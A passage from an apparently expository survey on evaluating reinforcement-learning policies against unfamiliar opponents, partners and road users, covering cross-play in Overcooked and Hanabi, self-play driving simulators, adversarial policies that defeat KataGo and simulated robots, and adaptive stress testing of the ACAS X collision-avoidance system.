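Since the comparison policy had no memory, some of the advantage could come from memory rather than from modelling. Further tests against familiar predators suggest that memory does not explain all of it. When the policy could see all the predators, the full method did better than the memoryless policy, but a single recurrent network with all four prediction tasks did not.

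### How unfamiliar held-out opponents really are

A test result depends heavily on where the held-out opponents come from. In *Equilibrium Policy Generalization*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two pursuers to catch an evader on networks of points and paths derived from 76 generated maps. The evader in training played a minimax strategy calculated for each network. Such an evader has few weaknesses to exploit, so the pursuers had to learn skills that work more generally. Calculated optimal pursuers also guided their training, which was less efficient without this guidance.

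The group then tested the frozen policy on ten new maps, most based on real places such as Times Square. The pursuers had 128 moves to get one of them next to the evader, which optimal pursuers would always have done.

| Evader in the test | Average success over ten maps | Success on the worst map |
|---|---|---|
| Learned evader from the same method | 100% | 100% |
| Evader trained against these pursuers | 87% | 56% |
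| Calculated optimal evader | 85% | 60% |

The pursuers had not met the learned evader in training. Testing them against this evader alone would have made them look perfect, but the optimal evader escaped in 40 per cent of games on one map. The pursuers had still learned something useful, since a simple strategy of taking the shortest path towards the optimal evader succeeded in only 27 per cent of games on average.

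The optimal evader is also not necessarily the hardest opponent for these pursuers. Its strategy is best against optimal pursuers and does not target the weaknesses of others. On two of the ten maps, the evader that had trained against the pursuers did slightly better than the optimal one.

In the poker game used by Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues, an opponent's strategy consists of two probabilities, that of bluffing with the lowest card and that of calling a bet with the middle card. The possible opponents fall into six regions, each with a single reply that is best against every opponent in it. The group trained the policy against six opponents and tested it against six others, one from each region. If the training opponents also covered all six regions, training had already included every reply the policy needed, and in the test it only had to identify which one to use.

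In the other two games, the same algorithm trained both the familiar and the held-out opponents. The group added a bonus for acting differently from the average of the opponents trained so far. This makes the opponents more varied, but they may still lack behaviour that a different algorithm or a person would find easily.

The held-out capture-the-flag opponents in *Beyond Static Evaluation* were also related to the training ones. All ten opponents were built-in or hand-written programs, and some of the held-out ones used techniques that appeared in training, such as auctions to assign roles. The method with the fixed pool still did far worse against the held-out opponents. A poor result against such closely related opponents is strong evidence of overfitting, but a policy that does well against them may still do badly against less similar ones.

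A policy's results can change completely against opponents from another source. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier self-play agent for an online strategy game. The agent reportedly won 77 per cent of its games against one hand-written program, but another program, written by the game's community, wins nearly every game against both the agent and the hand-written program.

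### What an average win rate hides

An average over held-out opponents depends on how many of each kind the tester includes. The policy in the dogfight study has an average win rate of 64 per cent against the seven unfamiliar opponents. Counting the near-identical versions as one opponent raises the average to 70 per cent. The lowest win rate is about 55 per cent either way, and it matters most if the opponent can choose how to fight.

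A good average can also hide a few bad results. *Beyond Static Evaluation* reports that its best method won 68.0 per cent of its games overall and more than 70 per cent against eight of the ten opponents, so its average against the other two must have been below 60 per cent.

Training methods can rank differently on average and worst-case results. In a small poker game, Lanctot and colleagues compared population training with neural fictitious self-play, in which a network learns to imitate the average of the policy's past strategies. Policies from population training won more against a fixed set of opponents, but those from fictitious self-play eventually became less exploitable. The researchers suggest that the population-trained policies had learned to recognise and exploit weak opponents, but gave up some safety against strong ones.

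Finding the opponent a policy does worst against takes many games. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, scores from three games per opponent had a rank correlation of 0.11 with scores from 20 to 40 games, so the short tests were almost useless for ranking strategies. Even with 20 games, a win rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, compared with 5 for 400 games. The lowest of several noisy scores is also likely to be too low, because a score is more likely to come out lowest if bad luck reduced it. A tester should therefore run new games against that opponent before reporting the result.

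## Simulation tests with unfamiliar partners and road users

Two agents can each be good at a shared task but fail when paired because they learned different conventions, as when two pilots have learned to pass oncoming aircraft on different sides. Researchers have measured such failures in simulated kitchens, card games and traffic, mostly by pairing agents that did not train together.

### How cross-play reveals conventions

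Suppose two cooks carry ingredients round a ring-shaped kitchen that is too narrow for them to pass each other. Four training runs produce four skilled pairs. Runs A and B settle on walking clockwise, and runs C and D on walking anticlockwise. This invented matrix gives the average score when a cook from one run works with a cook from another:

| | A (clockwise) | B (clockwise) | C (anticlockwise) | D (anticlockwise) |
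|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 180 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 180 | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 200 | 180 |
| D | 30 | 30 | 180 | 200 |

The average score is 200 on the diagonal and 80 off it. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) calls the difference, here 120 points, the self-play–cross-play gap. The scores also show that the problem is the direction of travel. A weak cook would have low scores along its whole row, but cook A scores 180 with B and 30 with C.

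If all four runs had settled on walking clockwise, the gap would have been only 20 points, and the test would have missed the problem. Runs of the same code with different random seeds may well share such habits. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* therefore also pairs agents from different implementations, and *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a test pairing agents from different algorithms.

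### Overcooked with human partners

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simulation that researchers still use, based on a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps and serve the soup for 20 points.

The group recorded 12 to 17 games played by people in each of five kitchens and split the recordings in two. They trained a network on each half to imitate human play. One network served as a training partner, and the other, called the proxy, was held out as the partner for testing.

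Agents trained by self-play scored very well when paired with themselves, but when paired with the proxy they struggled to match a network that merely imitated people. Some of this drop was unavoidable, because the proxy was a weaker cook than a second copy of the agent. To allow for that, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent with the proxy itself. The self-play agents scored well below this agent, so the proxy's weakness does not explain the whole drop. An agent trained with the other human imitation came closer to its score.

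The group then tested three types of agent with 60 people, each of whom played with only one type. In three kitchens, the agent trained with an imitation of a human player did better than both the self-play agent and one trained in a small population of agents. In the other two kitchens, it did about as well as the better of them. Its overall advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but the researchers had left out 41 games, including many in which people mainly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

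Many of the failures seemed to occur because the agent and its partner followed different conventions. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually expected movement in one direction and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one and waited there while the person filled the bottom one. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the differences were smaller with people than in simulation because people, unlike the proxy, can learn to work around such habits.

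### Ways to avoid depending on one convention

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and can give only a few hints. Carroll and colleagues describe earlier agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, a convention no human partner would immediately understand.

Other-play, a training method that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, discourages such codes by using the symmetries of the game. Swapping all the red and blue cards in Hanabi leaves the game unchanged, so nothing in the rules makes red a better signal than blue. Training with other-play works roughly as follows:

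1. Before each game, the algorithm shuffles the names of the colours for one player.
2. The two players play, and each sees the cards and hints under its own names.
3. The algorithm adjusts the policy to score better on average over all the shuffles.

A code based on red now fails in most games because the partner receives the hint as some other colour. Hints such as pointing out a card to show that it is playable still work however the colours are shuffled.

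Other-play removes only conventions that depend on a symmetry the designer knows in advance. If one pot is closer to the serving counter than the other, the two are not interchangeable, but a cook can still get into the habit of using only one.

Fictitious co-play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead trains a policy to cope with many partners. It has two stages:

1. Train several agents by self-play from different random starts, and save copies of each at different points in training, including unfinished ones.
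2. Freeze all these copies and train a new policy with them as partners.

Agents trained from different starting points may have different conventions, and the partly trained copies stand in for less skilled partners. The new policy therefore cannot rely on one convention or on a partner who always plays well.

The method can still leave out a whole type of partner. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where cooks can make onion or tomato soup. The self-play partners had all learned to make onion soup. When a person started a tomato soup, the policy added onions, and the mixture was worthless. The paper recommends adding training partners with different preferences, even if those preferences earn fewer points.

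*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only CoMeDi, which trains with deliberately different conventions, did better than an expert human partner, whose average score was 3.25, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.045). The researchers also examined 5,000 situations CoMeDi encountered with people where different conventions would have led to different behaviour. In 47 per cent of them, one known convention was more likely than all the others combined.

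Most recently, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, had language models write policies as computer programs and improve them using only games between copies of the same program. The programs achieved the best results so far on two coordination benchmarks, Overcooked V2 and Yokai. For Hanabi, the group also gave the agents shared conventions in plain language, as people often agree on conventions before playing, and then used the programs to steer self-play towards particular conventions. The resulting policies achieved the highest scores yet with two sets of bots trained on records of human games.

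Language models learn from human text, so the programs they write may start from conventions that people share. Programs written by the same language model may also agree with each other only because they come from the same model, so the Hanabi test with outside bots is more convincing than cross-play between the programs.

### Choosing the held-out partners

Researchers who choose their own test partners may choose ones that suit their method. The Melting Pot test suite reduces this problem by supplying standard background populations, which are groups of bots that developers do not use in training.

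The test procedure also affects the result. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) selected 12 held-out partners for each of its kitchens, from 24 or 60 candidates. The policy played five games with each partner from each of the two starting positions, 120 games in all. Swapping positions matters because a policy may have learned only one of the two jobs. However, the 120 games cover only 12 partners, and more games with the same partners would not show how the policy performs with others.

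### Driving learned without human examples

Road traffic also depends on conventions, but each driver has a separate destination. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy entirely by self-play, without recordings of human drivers, in a simulator called Gigaflow. The policy covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days.

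One network controlled every moving car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 at a time. Each agent had different reward weights, for example for staying in lane or stopping at red lights, so that they would not all behave alike. The network received each agent's own weights as an input, but not the others'. The simulator also made up to 5 per cent of agents occasionally blind to other vehicles, and made up to 10 per cent brake sharply at random moments. The policy therefore had to cope with road users whose intentions were hidden from it and who sometimes made mistakes.

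The group tested the frozen policy on three outside benchmarks, where it beat the previous best results. Whether the other road users react differs between the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Other road users | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Cars follow rules and can change lanes; some events are scripted, such as a pedestrian darting into the road | 92 to 99 on three sets of routes |
| nuPlan | Cars adjust their speed along the middle of a lane; pedestrians replay recordings | 93.8 |
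| Waymax | Cars adjust their speed along paths that human drivers took | 99.2 (on the group's own measure) |

The cars in nuPlan and Waymax follow versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for acceleration:

a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* the desired gap. For example, a car with a = 1 m/s² and v₀ = 15 m/s might be driving at 10 m/s behind another car at the same speed. With typical settings, its desired gap is 16 metres. At that gap it slows gently, at 0.2 m/s², and at 8 metres it brakes at 3.2 m/s². The car therefore reacts only to what is ahead in its path, and the formula does not make it let a merging driver in.

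The results are good evidence that the policy can drive among cars it never encountered in training. They are weaker evidence that it can drive among human drivers, because the human recordings supplied starting positions and some paths but not reactions. High scores on nuPlan also require little negotiation. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that PDM, a hand-written planner that cannot change lanes, scores 92.1 on the same nuPlan scenarios.

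The Gigaflow policy collided in 15 of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute nine of these collisions to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to replayed pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other vehicles that ran red lights. In Waymax, the policy collided in 187 of 44,097 scenarios, and they consider it at fault in five. In CARLA, a third of its penalties came from gridlocks caused by the simulator's traffic. The researchers made these judgements themselves but published videos of the failures.

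Their most striking figure, more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, comes from a different test, in which the same policy controlled every road user with settings that favoured safety. This is a self-play score, like those on the diagonal of the kitchen matrix, so it is weak evidence of how often the policy would crash among unfamiliar road users.

### The same policy in different traffic

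Distelzweig and colleagues measured this difference directly for their self-play policy, which had a simple reward for reaching its goal without crashing or leaving the road. They tested both the policy and PDM in 1,000 demanding scenarios with different kinds of traffic. "At fault" means the tested car caused a collision.

| Other traffic | Self-play: at fault | Self-play: reached goal | PDM: at fault | PDM: reached goal |
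|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy of the same kind | 0.5% | 96.9% | 0.9% | 30.6% |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 4.0% | 80.2% | 1.7% | 24.8% |
| Network that imitates human driving | 4.6% | 81.5% | 1.0% | 31.2% |
| Cautious self-play drivers | 5.1% | 69.6% | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| Replayed recordings | 21.2% | 63.7% | 3.1% | 21.2% |

The self-play policy caused at least eight times as many collisions in every other kind of traffic shown here as in self-play traffic. PDM usually caused fewer collisions, but it seldom reached its goal. A hybrid used PDM when PDM had a workable plan and the learned policy when it did not. In Intelligent Driver Model traffic, the hybrid caused collisions in 0.8 per cent of scenarios and reached its goal in 76.7 per cent, but with replayed recordings it caused collisions in 11.5 per cent.

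The 21.2 per cent figure somewhat overstates the danger, because recorded cars do not react. But the cars in the three middle rows do react, and the policy still caused 8 to 10 times as many collisions among them as among cars driven by the same policy.

More training did not steadily reduce the policy's collisions with Intelligent Driver Model traffic. Over 100 billion steps of experience, these remained about ten times as frequent as collisions with vehicles driven by the same policy, which stayed near zero.

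Distelzweig and colleagues credit Gigaflow's success to its varied reward weights, but their own results suggest that this variation is not enough by itself. With a normal driving style, a policy they trained with varied weights still caused collisions in 3.7 per cent of the same scenarios with Intelligent Driver Model traffic, only slightly below the 4.0 per cent in the table. Gigaflow trained for about ten times as many steps and included erratic drivers, and either difference may have contributed to its success.

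Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a smaller version of the Gigaflow approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their better policy on Waymax collided in 2.2 per cent of scenarios, compared with Gigaflow's 0.43 per cent. In CARLA, it scored between 17 and 29, far below Gigaflow, mainly because of traffic lights, stop signs and wrong turns. It collided with vehicles and pedestrians at roughly the same rate as Gigaflow.

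One of their tests shows that the policy learned a convention that works only with copies of itself. In 63 scenarios, one car approached a junction on the main road and another on a side road with a stop line. The policy controlled both cars, and they never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of cases. Hiding the stop lines changed which car gave way in only one scenario. A human driver on the main road would expect priority, so the same behaviour could cause a crash.

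The policy showed a similar weakness with CARLA's cars. When it overtook and met an oncoming car, both sometimes braked and then stayed stopped because neither could resolve the situation.

### Adding a small amount of human driving

Self-play cannot determine which of several equally good conventions people use. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, supplied this information with 30 minutes of recorded driving. Their method has two stages:

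1. Train a network to imitate the recorded drivers, then freeze it.
2. Train a new policy by self-play, with a penalty that grows as its choice of actions departs from that of the imitation network.

The imitation network completed only 37 per cent of scenarios without a collision or leaving the road, but it just had to nudge the policy towards human habits. The policy learned to drive safely through self-play.

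The group tested the policies in 10,000 new scenarios with replayed human traffic. At-fault collisions fell from 2.1 per cent with pure self-play to 0.7 per cent with the human data. In a separate analysis of severity, the share of collisions above 15 miles per hour fell from 23 to 2 per cent. The policy trained with human data also drove less hurriedly, averaging 64 time steps instead of 38, but it left the road more often, in 1.4 per cent of scenarios instead of 0.6.

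These results show that the policy fits in with recorded human movements, but they do not show how people would react to it. Policies trained among replayed cars caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of replay scenarios, but in 0.8 to 1.2 per cent when they drove among copies of themselves. A policy can therefore have a low collision rate in replay because it trained with traffic that never reacts.

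### Varied partners or varied environments

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent trained in many kitchens might have to learn more general ways of coordinating, even without human data. Jha and colleagues pursued this idea in 2025 with cross-environment cooperation, which varies the environments instead of the partners.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that adding more varied partners often fails to make a policy reliable with strangers. Their method creates virtual versions of an environment by blocking certain states, and it did better than other methods on several benchmarks, including with people. Blocking states also changes how the partners behave. For example, if the short route to the pot is blocked in a virtual kitchen, the partner learns to take the long one, and in the ordinary kitchen it is then inefficient,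 as a person might be. The method's success is therefore evidence for varying both environments and partners.

The driving results do not distinguish between them either. Gigaflow's eight basic maps had 136 kilometres of road, which the simulator stretched and flipped into 128 variants, while the Tartu map had 436 kilometres. The Tartu policies were no better, but their networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and they trained on 57 and 630 years of driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500.

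*Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) trained a policy on 22 stretches of American motorway and tested it in 512 scenarios from a dataset of real motorway traffic. The policy clearly outperformed an earlier self-play method. It appears to have controlled all the vehicles in the test, so the test involved unfamiliar roads but no unfamiliar drivers.

Suitable training partners can also come from sources other than self-play. *DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play with training a single car among a mixture of recorded and rule-driven traffic. The two methods had similar average results over six evaluations, even though the self-play policies trained for twice as many updates.

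A direct comparison would train four policies for the same number of steps, one for each combination of one or many kitchens with one or many partners. Each policy would then work with the same held-out partners in familiar and unfamiliar kitchens. If the policy trained in many kitchens with one partner did as well with the held-out partners as the policy trained in one kitchen with many partners, varied environments could replace varied partners, at least for that task.

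## Tests that search for behaviour that defeats a policy

A policy that does well on average with held-out opponents, partners or road users may still fail every time it meets one whose behaviour the tester did not think of. To check whether anything defeats the policy, researchers have a computer search for behaviour that makes it fail.

### Training an adversary

The search is easiest when the policy under test, often called the victim, stays frozen. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, point out that a frozen victim is part of the other player's environment, so finding an opponent that beats it becomes an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The tester trains a second policy, the adversary, against the victim and rewards it when the victim loses. The adversary then plays new encounters with the victim, and its success rate shows how badly the victim can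 do.

The adversary only approximates a best response, so its success gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, and the true figure may be much higher. For example, the pursuer that always guards left is exploitable by 30 percentage points, but if the search stops at an evader that breaks right 80 per cent of the time, the measured exploitability is only 18 points.

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured how much of a known weakness such a search finds. They trained adversaries against very simple poker strategies whose exact exploitability they knew. The search found 98.9 per cent of the exploitability for a strategy that acted at random, but only 69 per cent for one that always called. An older method built specially for poker found 64.6 and 99.1 per cent respectively. A tester should therefore run more than one kind of search and report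 the largest weakness found.

Exploitability is the same for a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play and a program that always resigns, since both lose every game against the best reply. Timbers and colleagues suggest also considering how much training the adversary needed.

### Simulated robots that win by lying down

Gleave and colleagues attacked policies that controlled simulated humanoid robots and had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. The adversaries they used against these policies trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent as many.

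In one game, a runner had to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47 per cent of the time, and the adversarial blocker won 86 per cent. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without touching it.

The researchers then hid the blocker from the runner by fixing the blocker's observed position at a typical starting value. The runner beat the adversary in 99 per cent of games, but did worse against the ordinary blocker, which won 78 per cent. The adversary had therefore won by influencing the runner's observations, not by getting in its way.

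Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of the time, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to defeat the runner. A test with a few odd opponents would have made the runner look robust. In a penalty shootout, however, the same kinds of opponent won up to 30 to 50 per cent of the time.

The attack did not always work. In sumo wrestling, where falling over means losing, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. It beat one victim in 88 per cent of bouts, but it beat two others in only 62 and 45 per cent, less often than ordinary opponents did. The attack also did poorly when both wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the four-legged victims were less vulnerable because they observed fewer joint positions that the adversary could control. A four-legged robot is probably also harder to topple, and the experiment does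 not separate the two explanations.

When the group retrained the runner against the adversary, the adversary's win rate fell from 87 to about 10 per cent. But a new adversary trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first had. The new adversary had to trip the runner up to win, so retraining had fixed the first weakness but left another.

### An amateur-level opponent that beats a superhuman Go program

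The humanoid policies were far from expert, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, using KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and can capture groups of stones by enclosing them. KataGo learned by self-play and searches ahead before each move. Its strength depends partly on the amount of search, which is counted in "visits".

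The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game with the adversary ahead under computer scoring rules. A hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass stopped this completely. A second adversary, trained against the patched program, got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
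|---|---|---|
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search reduced KataGo's weakness but did not remove it. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, and a move with 10 million visits can take over an hour on a good home computer. For most of each lost game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was typically above 99 per cent, often until one move before the capture.

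Amateurs beat the adversary at Go, although its training had used about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's. It had learned one way to beat KataGo and little else, so a ranking based on ordinary games would not have predicted its wins.

A Go expert in the group learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. The expert won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo player on a public server, and also won after giving KataGo a head start of nine stones. For comparison, the Chinese news site 观察者网's report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) describes a July 2026 match in which Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a head start of two stones. Shin played solidly for territory, and few had expected the result.

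Two other superhuman Go programs shared the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. People playing the strategy themselves also beat both programs.

KataGo's developer, who writes as lightvector, wrote on a Go forum that networks like KataGo's were already known to misjudge ring-shaped groups. A network may learn a faulty method, which is roughly to follow a group in every direction, counting the features that keep it alive, until the group ends. A ring has no end, so the network may count the same features more than once.

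### Attempts to harden Go programs

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had added positions from the ring attack to a small share of its training games. For the second, the group alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

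| Defence | Original adversary's win rate | Win rate of an adversary trained against the defence | KataGo-style search in the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions from the attack | 0% | 65% | 4,096 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few per cent | 42% | 65,536 visits |
| Transformer network | 2.5% | 78% | 65,536 visits |

Before any defence was added, the original adversary won 97 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. A test with that adversary alone would have made all three defences look successful. The amounts of search differ, so the table cannot be used to rank the defences. Tseng and colleagues also report that a retrained adversary won 92 per cent of games against the first defence, presumably with less search by KataGo.

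The first defence also failed against a new kind of attack, in which KataGo gave away two stones and then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The adversary using this attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits after using 6 per cent as much computing as its victim. KataGo's developers added positions from the new attacks to its training, but another ring attack then won 56 per cent of games against the updated program at 65,536 visits.

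Repeated hardening gave partial protection. An adversary not used in the nine rounds won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, another adversary won 91.5 per cent at 512 visits and 5 per cent at 4,096. The ninth adversary still won 42 per cent at 65,536 visits, although it took only about a quarter as much computing to produce as its victim.

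The new ring attacks differed from the old ones in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. Humans can defend against all of them in much the same way, but the networks did not generalise from one to the next. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, KataGo's developer suggests that the network has many separate flaws because ring-shaped groups come in an enormous number of variants and rarely appear in self-play. On this account, each adversary finds only one or two of the flaws because those are enough to win.

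If that is right, a defence needs many varied attacks, and these take a lot of computing to produce. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less computing and searches for varied situations that a policy handles badly, without training an opponent.

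Researchers have also trained adversaries to measure exploitability in other games. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trains a separate adversary for each playing position against a self-play agent for Liar's Poker, and uses the adversary's average reward per round as the estimate of exploitability. *Reinforcement Learning* reports that almost all the policies trained by two-player methods were harder to exploit than a policy trained in a single-player setting, but newly trained adversaries eventually won more than half of their games against the policies from every method.

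Hardening can also damage ordinary performance. One of the runners that Gleave and colleagues retrained lost the ability to play against the normal blocker. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), victims retrained against three adversarial agents never reached a stable policy and became worse at their normal task. A tester should therefore repeat the ordinary tests after hardening.

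### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure, whereas adversarial training usually rewards any failure equally, however improbable the behaviour that causes it. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The method treats the system as a black box, so it would work the same way on a neural policy.

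The search needs a model of how probable each event is, such as a turn by another aircraft. It chooses the events in a simulated encounter and adds up a score:

- At each step, it adds the logarithm of the chosen event's probability.
- If the encounter ends in failure, it adds a fixed bonus.
- If the encounter ends safely, it subtracts the miss distance, so that near misses score better than wide ones.

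Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among sequences that end in failure, the most probable one has the highest score. In an invented example, at each of three steps another aircraft flies straight with probability 0.9, turns gently with probability 0.09 or turns hard with probability 0.01. A collision adds a bonus of 100 to the score.

| Other aircraft's moves | Probability | Sum of logarithms | Outcome | Score |
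|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, straight, straight | 0.729 | −0.32 | misses by 900 feet | −900.32 |
| Straight, gentle, gentle | 0.00729 | −4.92 | collision | 95.08 |
| Straight, straight, hard | 0.0081 | −4.82 | collision | 95.18 |
| Hard, hard, hard | 0.000001 | −13.82 | collision | 86.18 |

The search would return the third sequence because one hard turn is slightly more probable than two gentle ones. The score does not depend on how severe the collision is.

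For ACAS X, failure meant that two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The probabilities for the pilots' ordinary flying came from a model fitted to American radar data. Lee and colleagues found failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. In a comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation with the same computing time found none.

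The search deliberately steered each encounter towards a collision, so these results are not failure rates. In two large sets of randomly simulated encounters, a version of ACAS X failed about 2 to 4 times in 10,000. The search showed how these rare failures happen. In some, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the instructed climb began from below the other aircraft. In others, three aircraft received conflicting messages and all held the same vertical speed while approaching each other. The ACAS X team already knew of this fault and was working on it.

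Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, did not. They found such encounters from 10 of 2,700 starting situations. They then did the reverse search and found encounters in which only TCAS failed from 22 of 2,700. This comparison helps to separate weaknesses of one system from encounters that are hard for any system.

Researchers have since applied the method elsewhere, for example to ship control systems in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). Others have looked for the few failures of policies that almost always succeed. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) prioritises the hardest tasks but still spreads tests over the rest, since failures may occur there too. *DreamTest* (2026) warns that searches which start from known failures may just find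 them again, so it reruns each recorded case with the final policy and counts only new failures.

### Whether such behaviour would occur in practice

The main objection to these searches is that nobody would behave like the adversary, which is often true of a lead aircraft on a set route. Suppose a strange pattern of turns always makes a wingman lose formation, but leads fly it by chance in only one flight in 100,000. Fixing this weakness would prevent one failure in 100,000 flights, so improving the policy on ordinary turns might be more useful. The failure would still deserve attention if it led to a collision, or if milder and more common turns also caused it.

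An opponent who knows the pattern can fly it in every encounter, so its past frequency is a poor guide to how often it will occur. KataGo's history illustrates this. Many people had used the program since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the ring weakness before their work. After they published the strategy, other players used it to beat several top programs.

A motivated opponent still has to find the weakness. The adversaries of Gleave and Wang trained in very many encounters with a frozen victim policy, and Wang's could also query KataGo's network. An enemy pilot who meets a policy once cannot train this way, unless someone obtains a copy of the policy or a similar one. But the Go expert needed only records of the adversary's games to learn the attack, so one successful search can let many people exploit a weakness. Freezing a policy after safety checks, as is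 standard for safety-critical systems, also leaves its weaknesses unchanged and gives opponents more time to find them.

Road users fall somewhere in between. Few drivers want a crash, but a driver who learns that an automated car always brakes when someone edges forward has a reason to edge forward again.

Weighting failures by likelihood resolves the objection for agents that are not trying to defeat the policy, provided the probabilities are realistic. In the ACAS X study, some failures required a pilot to accelerate suddenly towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues think these failures were even rarer than their model implied, because it left out the early traffic warnings that pilots receive. A model of ordinary flying would give too low a probability to the manoeuvres an opponent might choose.

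In that case, it is better to restrict the search to what is physically possible. The Go adversary made only legal moves, and the fallen blocker could affect the runner's observations only by moving its own simulated body. A search against the wingman could allow the lead any turn that a real aircraft could make. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) notes that newer searches use physical limits, but that these are not enough for disturbances to sensor data, because a drone's own monitoring system might detect a physically possible disturbance.

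A search may also find failures that no policy could have avoided. Lee and colleagues give the example of a crash with an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment. Testers should exclude these failures when judging how well a policy generalises.

### When a search finds nothing

A failed search shows only that one method did not find a failure with a given amount of computing. When Lee and colleagues found no near-collision in an encounter, they could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one.

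A search can fail because the adversary stops learning or never starts. Timbers and colleagues trained adversaries against a chess program at several stages of its training. The adversaries beat an early version but not later ones, and the researchers think those facing the later versions never won a game to learn from. The later versions may have been harder to exploit, but the result does not show how much harder. In the nine-round Go experiment, three intermediate versions of KataGo also seemed to resist their adversaries. The final adversary beat all three, so the earlier adversaries' training had probably stalled.

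A search that finds no failure also does not give a statistical limit on the failure rate, as random tests do. The 1 per cent limit for 300 flights without a failure holds only if the flights are drawn at random, and in a search the choice of flights depends on earlier results.

A search that finds nothing is more informative if the same method has found known weaknesses in similar policies. For the wingman, a tester could train a second policy with a deliberate fault, such as losing formation after two quick left turns, and check that the search finds it. If the search finds that fault but finds none in the original wingman with the same computing budget, the original probably has no fault that is equally easy to find.

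## Flight tests, road trials and matches against people

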